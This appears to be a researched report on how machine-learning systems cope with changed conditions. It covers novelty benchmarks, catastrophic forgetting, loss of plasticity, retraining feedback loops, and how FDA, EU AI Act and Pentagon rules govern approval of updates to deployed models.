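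performance task improvement = P(agent, after) / [P(agent, after) + P(baseline, after)]

Suppose the baseline wins 0.80 of its games before the change and 0.30 after it, and the agent wins 0.60 after it. The agent's novelty reaction performance is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, so it wins three-quarters as often as the baseline did under the old rules. Its performance task improvement is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67. A value of 0.5 would mean the agent did no better than the baseline after the change.

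These ratios do not show whether the agent adapted, since an agent that won 60% of its games throughout would get the same scores. To measure learning, the evaluators also calculated performance task improvement separately for the first tenth and the last tenth of the games after the change.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives an independent evaluator's results for one Monopoly agent. The agent played against three baseline agents, so it would win 25% of the games if all four were equally good. The table shows some of the results for new classes of object, new attributes and new representations.

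| Novelty | Agent's detection rate | Agent's win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

Detecting novelties was neither sufficient nor necessary for good play. The agent detected hard class novelties twice as often as any competitor, but its win rate fell almost to chance, and a competitor won far more often. It detected only a third of the hard representation novelties but won more games with them than with no novelty.

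Some changes may also have been impossible to notice. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) describes another Monopoly agent, which outside evaluators tested in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. Because Monopoly depends heavily on chance, the agent sometimes never took a particular action during the whole evaluation, so it could not have discovered a new rule about that action.

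Holder and colleagues draw similar conclusions from the programme as a whole. Some agents coped without adapting because their methods did not depend on whatever had changed. Identifying the type of novelty did not significantly help agents adapt to it. Agents that played games could look for information by trying things out, while image classifiers had to ask for labels. The researchers found no clear way to predict how difficult a change would be. Keeping the novelties secret made the test fairer but made the results harder for outside reviewers to verify.

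Several of the agents planned with an explicit model of the rules. One of them, Coltrane, looked for the smallest change to its model that would explain what it had observed. This approach suits games, where a single changed rule can explain many unexpected observations. It may be harder to apply to a network whose knowledge is spread over millions of parameters. In a separate test with new physical rules in a version of Angry Birds, people did better than the AI agents.

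### Changes before and during a task

The timing of a change can matter as much as its type. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) is a benchmark that tests simulated robot arms on tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The researchers tested 17 robot policies on eight tasks, introducing 22 kinds of change before a task began and 20 kinds while the arm was working.

Changes made before the task reduced the policies' success rates by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, about 32 on average. Changes during the task reduced them by 16.7 to 32.5 points, 26.5 on average. The two sets contain different changes, so these averages do not show that changes during a task are easier to handle.

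For LingBot-VA, the policy with the highest success rate under changes during a task, whether a change did more harm at the start or partway through depended on what changed. It succeeded 56.7% of the time when the container was in a new position from the start, but only 29.2% of the time when the container moved during the task. It succeeded only 6.3% of the time when the camera was different from the start, but 60.8% of the time when the camera changed later. This is possibly because moving the container disrupts a movement already under way, while a late camera change leaves less of the task to complete with unfamiliar images.

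The researchers also saw policies reach for an object's usual position after it had been moved, make the same grasp after it had been removed, and move almost the same way when the instruction was meaningless. The policies seem to have relied on shortcuts, although the researchers say these examples do not prove that the policies had memorised their movements.

Pausing after a change raised the average success rate of four of the five policies by between 18.9 and 28.1 percentage points, but lowered that of the other by 15.7. Repeating movements from an undisturbed run lowered the average for all five. Taking new images more often had no consistent benefit. Average success was 21.6% when a policy completed its whole planned sequence of movements before taking a new image, 24.1% when it completed half, and 19.2% when it completed an eighth.

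A policy that copes with two changes separately can still fail when they occur together. The policy π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time with one change and 92.5% with another. If the two had caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 65% of the time with both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Four other policies also fell to between 9% and 13%. A policy that always completed one of the eight tasks and always failed the rest would score 12.5%, so the combination may have made most of the tasks extremely difficult for any policy.

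### Using a general-purpose model instead

Replacing a narrow component with a general-purpose model may not prevent these failures. Many of the policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* are large models that combine vision, language and action and can follow written instructions for many tasks, yet all of these lost a substantial part of their performance when conditions changed. One policy, FastWAM, succeeded 97.8% of the time under ordinary conditions but only 55.9% under changes made beforehand.

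Newer models do better. OpenVLA, one of the older ones, averaged 33.9% under changes made before a task and 36.4% under changes made during one. MolmoAct2, from 2026, averaged 71.2% and 76.9%. It also lost less relative to ordinary conditions, dropping 26.0 and 20.3 percentage points compared with 30.7 and 28.2 for OpenVLA. These results show that a general-purpose model can still fail when its conditions change, but the benchmark included no single-task policies, so it cannot show whether a general-purpose model is more robust than a narrow one on the same task.

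Training for particular changes also remained useful. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, covering five families of change. On other tasks with the same kinds of change, its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. The rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the arm's path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a changed camera.

Training for a different set of changes helped much less. One version of the OpenVLA-OFT policy was also trained on data from LIBERO-Plus, an earlier robustness benchmark. It averaged 59.2% under changes made beforehand, compared with 59.3% for a version trained only on the original tasks.

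The best argument for a general-purpose model is that it may already have knowledge that a narrow one lacks. The fruit sorter could not determine from photographs whether the new variety was ripe when green or when yellow, but a model trained on books about fruit might have that information, which would let it make a justified assumption instead of a guess. A general-purpose model would still need feedback, as a narrow one does, to learn facts that nobody has recorded, such as how a hospital's new scanner distorts images or what fraudsters started doing last week.

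A general-purpose model can also support a narrow system without replacing it. Holder and colleagues suggest combining a language model's knowledge and reasoning with a system that reacts to its sensors in real time. The language model could consider why a robot keeps slipping while a fast controller like RMA's keeps it upright. General-purpose models can also help developers train a robot policy for changes before it meets them in operation. For example, some of the 39,390 training demonstrations in LIBERO-Pro2.0 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

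## Learning after deployment and who approves the changes

The four-legged robot with rapid motor adaptation changes its gait when it steps onto an oily sheet, but its parameters stay fixed, so it has to estimate how slippery the sheet is each time it steps onto it. A system that learned from use would keep that information in its parameters. Developers of safety-critical systems rarely allow such learning, because continued training can damage a network and because the deployed model would no longer be the one they tested.

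### New learning overwrites old

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that add one, such as 3 + 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it only on sums that add two, and it quickly stopped getting the first set right. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network stores all its skills in the same parameters, and training on new examples changes whichever parameters reduce the error on those examples, even if earlier skills depend on them.

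Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, which both start at zero. The error on the old task is a², so that task needs a = 0. The error on the new task is (a + b − 2)². Ordinary training on the new task moves both parameters equally and stops at a = b = 1, which solves the new task but raises the error on the old one from 0 to 1. Setting a = 0 and b = 2 would have solved both, but the new examples don't favour those values over a = b = 1.

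James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2017 called elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty for moving parameters that earlier tasks depend on:

total error = new-task error + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of parameter i after the old task, F_i measures how much the old task depends on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, F is large for a and zero for b, so training leaves a at 0 and moves b to 2. If the new task had needed a = 2, training with the penalty could only have reached a compromise between 0 and 2.

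Replay, an older remedy, mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training. The combined error in the example is then a² + (a + b − 2)², which is lowest at a = 0 and b = 2. Replay works only if the operator is allowed to keep the old data, and in medicine privacy rules can prevent that. Someone also has to decide which old examples are still correct, because after a concept shift the network should forget some of them.

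### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for long enough can also become worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, demonstrated this loss of plasticity with thousands of successive tasks made from ImageNet. In each task, a network had to tell two classes apart after training on 600 small images of each. It then moved on to another pair, keeping all its parameters except those of the output layer. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model. The later tasks were no harder on average, so the decline came from the network.

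The team's 2024 paper in *Nature* added a test closer to how a company might extend a product. A network learned 5 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then 5 more, and so on. All the earlier images stayed available, so forgetting could not explain a decline. The network at first did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after about 40 classes, and its accuracy was about 5% lower with all 100.

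One cause is that some units stop responding to any input, and training can no longer change them. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the units that contribute least to the output. At a rate of one in 10,000 per training step, it would reset one unit in a 500-unit layer every 20 steps. In their experiments, this preserved the ability to learn. A standard technique that pulls parameters towards zero also helped considerably.

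Resetting little-used units does not stop training from overwriting useful ones. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) presents a method to reduce both forgetting and loss of plasticity by making small changes to the units that matter most to performance and larger, partly random changes to the rest. The method matched or beat those it was compared with on problems that changed hundreds of times without warning. Researchers still do not agree on why networks lose plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites work that attributes the loss to inactive units, noise and the shape of the error surface.

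### Decisions that change the data

Even a network that neither forgot nor stopped learning could learn the wrong thing from data that its own predictions had changed. Suppose a hospital program estimates each patient's risk of dying and alerts doctors if it is above 10%. Of every 1,000 patients with a certain warning sign, 200 would die without extra treatment. The program flags them all, doctors treat them, and only 50 die. When the program retrains on the new records, it learns that the sign goes with a 5% risk and stops flagging these patients, so doctors stop giving the extra treatment and 200 of the next 1,000 die. Retraining again would bring the alerts back.

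In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated feedback loops in which a model's alerts affect the data later used to retrain it, using about 130,000 critical-care admissions at two US health systems. The specificity of models that predicted deaths fell by 9% to 39% after one round of retraining on such data.

A lender has a related problem, because it sees repayments only from the people it lends to. If a group that it always rejects becomes a good risk, its data will never show this. To find out, it could approve a random 1% of the applicants it would otherwise reject, or 100 in every 10,000. A hospital cannot so easily withhold alerts from a random group of patients. It can instead record who received the extra treatment and estimate what would have happened without it, but the estimate is reliable only if the records include everything that influenced the doctors' decisions.

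### Retraining outside the system

Most developers keep the deployed model locked and train new versions separately. They collect the model's failures, determine the correct answers, train a new version, test it, get it approved and release it. Training on old and new data together prevents most forgetting, and starting from fresh parameters avoids the loss of plasticity. Feedback loops still affect the data, but people have a chance to notice them before the new version is released.

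Tan describes detecting drift, retraining, revalidating and redeploying a model as "a continuous tax", and says simple hand-written rules need none of this work. He argues that in systems software, a mediocre but robust rule often works better than a model that is excellent only under its training conditions. He also distinguishes producing a new version from approving it for use. Approval involves deciding whether the version is valid, when to release it, what to monitor and how to undo it.

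The main weakness of this loop is its delay. Suppose a company releases a new version every P days, and the data behind each version are L days old on the day of release. Just before the next release they are L + P days old, so their average age is

L + P/2

If preparing a version takes 60 days and a new one comes out every 90 days, the version in use is on average 105 days out of date. If the error rate rises by one percentage point every 30 days, the system is on average 3.5 points worse than an up-to-date one, and 5 points worse at the end of each cycle. Halving the preparation time would reduce the average age by 30 days, while releasing versions twice as often would reduce it by 22.5 days.

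Whether such a delay matters depends on how fast conditions change, so different changes need different responses.

| Change | Time available | A response that is fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| A robot steps onto ice | Less than a second | Adjustment within a locked model |
| A storm floods roads | Hours | A temporary limit on where the system operates |
| Fraudsters change tactics | Days | New settings within a tested range, or more human checks |
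| A hospital replaces its scanner | Months of notice | Recalibration before the first patient |
| The mix of patients changes | Years | Offline retraining |

### A hospital model over ten years

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues studied clinical drift in a model that predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They used the records of 143,049 adults admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. They found shifts in the data linked to patients' characteristics, hospital type, how patients were admitted and which laboratory tests they had. Some of these shifts made the predictions worse.

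In one study of a model that predicted patient deaths, a monitor checked only the model's inputs, so it could detect shifts before the outcomes were known. Retraining the model whenever the monitor detected a shift improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. The experiment used past records, so testing new versions put no patients at risk. A manufacturer that wanted to retrain a device in use this way would first need a regulator's permission.

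### Changes the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For a model that needs regular retraining, this could mean repeated reviews. Since 2022, section 515C of the country's food and drug law has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, it can make the planned changes without a new submission.

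The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers all three main routes to the US market for devices. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. In the methods section, the manufacturer has to state how it will decide whether a changed device is still safe and effective. According to Healthcare Dive, every change must be specific enough to test and stay within the device's intended use. The manufacturer also has to say whether changes will be automatic or manual, so a plan could in principle cover a device that updates itself.

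Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission. In an example from a 2019 FDA discussion paper, a program analyses the heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm if a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan is to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies, so a retrained version that does this needs no new submission. If the new version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer must make a new submission to advertise this, because the plan did not include that claim.

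*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease without surgery. Under the update plan, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The developers also had to show that the new version was not appreciably worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

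The last requirement is hard to meet for small groups. Suppose 40 patients in a group have the disease and the two versions disagree on eight of them, with each version correct on four of those eight. The measured difference in sensitivity is zero, but the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. With 400 patients and 80 disagreements, the margin would be about 4 points.

Most manufacturers do not yet have such plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 devices authorised in 2024. Of these, 28 (16.7%) had a plan, including 15 in radiology. The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, so devices with a plan are probably a small minority. The 2024 count doesn't show how many manufacturers have used their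 plans.

### European rules for systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act defines AI systems to include both locked and learning ones, and it places additional duties on developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn. Article 15 requires these developers to eliminate feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or to reduce the risk as far as possible. The hospital program that stopped flagging patients because its own alerts had saved them is an example of this danger.

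Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. As with the FDA's plans, the regulator or assessor examines a range of future changes once, and a change outside that range may need a new assessment.

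These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products already covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028. In the Act as passed in 2024, this second group includes medical devices.

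High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. This spares suppliers the cost of reworking old products but also gives them a reason to leave an ageing model unchanged.

### Retesting autonomous weapons

Military systems face opponents who change conditions on purpose, so their developers need to be able to update them quickly. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies to weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and to some with less autonomy. Before the military fields a weapon that needs senior approval, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

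The directive also requires that any change made after a weapon's initial operational testing be verified and tested to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers look for new operating states, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order additional tests of each one. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need testing again.

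The passage on retesting does not mention machine learning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives learning as an example of a change that would require new tests, which is a reasonable reading of "any further changes". But the procedure is easier to apply to software with separate modes, such as searching and tracking, than to a neural network. Retraining could change what a network recognises in every mode without adding a new mode. Testers would have to catch that change under the directive's broader instruction to identify "other relevant changes".

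Senior officials must also review a weapon again, before development and before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A locked weapon may therefore need new approval if the military wants to use it somewhere else. Some defensive weapons under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

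In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego warned that an update that significantly reduced safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm.

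The memorandum also requires government agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify a military AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could not send out a retrained model as a routine update.

### A tested model or an up-to-date one

*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that an algorithm that continues to learn could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* makes the opposite objection, that validating a device once wrongly assumes it will never need to change. Both concerns are justified. A locked model still behaves as it did in its tests, but those tests may no longer represent the conditions it works in. Continued learning may suit the model better to the new conditions, but its current version may be untested.

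Whether locking a model is riskier than updating it depends on how fast conditions change and how often updates go wrong. Suppose a locked model's error rate rises by 0.5 percentage points a month, which adds an average of 3 points over a year. Monthly updates would reduce this average to 0.25 points. If one update in 20 has a fault that adds 10 points for a month, faults add another 0.5 points on average, for a total of 0.75, so updating is still much better. If conditions change only a tenth as fast, the locked model averages 0.3 added points and the updated one 0.525, so locking is better.

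Developers can reduce the risk from updates by limiting what an update may change. If a program may adjust only its alarm threshold, from 0.40 to 0.60 in steps of 0.01, engineers can test all 21 versions in advance. Ten settings with ten possible values each have ten billion combinations, which is too many to test. Tan recommends designing a system so that the decisions that go out of date fastest are the easiest to revise. Limiting how much a network's parameters may change gives weaker protection, because a small change can alter the answer for many borderline inputs.

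Small losses can also accumulate. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, twelve updates could reduce a detector's sensitivity from 90% to 78%, even though each one passed its test. The biostatistician Jean Feng and two colleagues analysed this problem, which they call bio-creep, in 2021. Fibresolve's plan guards against it by requiring new versions to meet the original targets, as well as comparing them with the previous version.

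Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is quick if the developer has kept that version ready. But it cannot reverse a missed diagnosis, and the earlier version may no longer suit current conditions. Developers must also first discover that the new version is worse. For a cancer screening program, that could take years, until patients whose tumours it missed develop symptoms.

In a staged release, the new version initially handles only a small share of cases. Suppose it has a serious fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases, and the company handles 100,000 cases a day. If 1% of them go to the new version, the company needs about 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. A full release would give the same chance within hours. But if the company then takes two days to confirm the fault and withdraw the version, a full release causes about 20 more failures in that time, while a staged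 release causes 0.2 on average. However, the staged release makes most users wait an extra month for the update, which may itself correct a dangerous fault.

Developers can avoid even those few failures by running the new version silently alongside the old one, as researchers did when they tested Google's mammography system without letting it influence care. This works well for a classifier but reveals less about a self-driving car, because the old version is still steering and the new one is never tested in the situations its own mistakes would create. A short trial of either kind may also miss rare conditions, such as a city-wide power cut.
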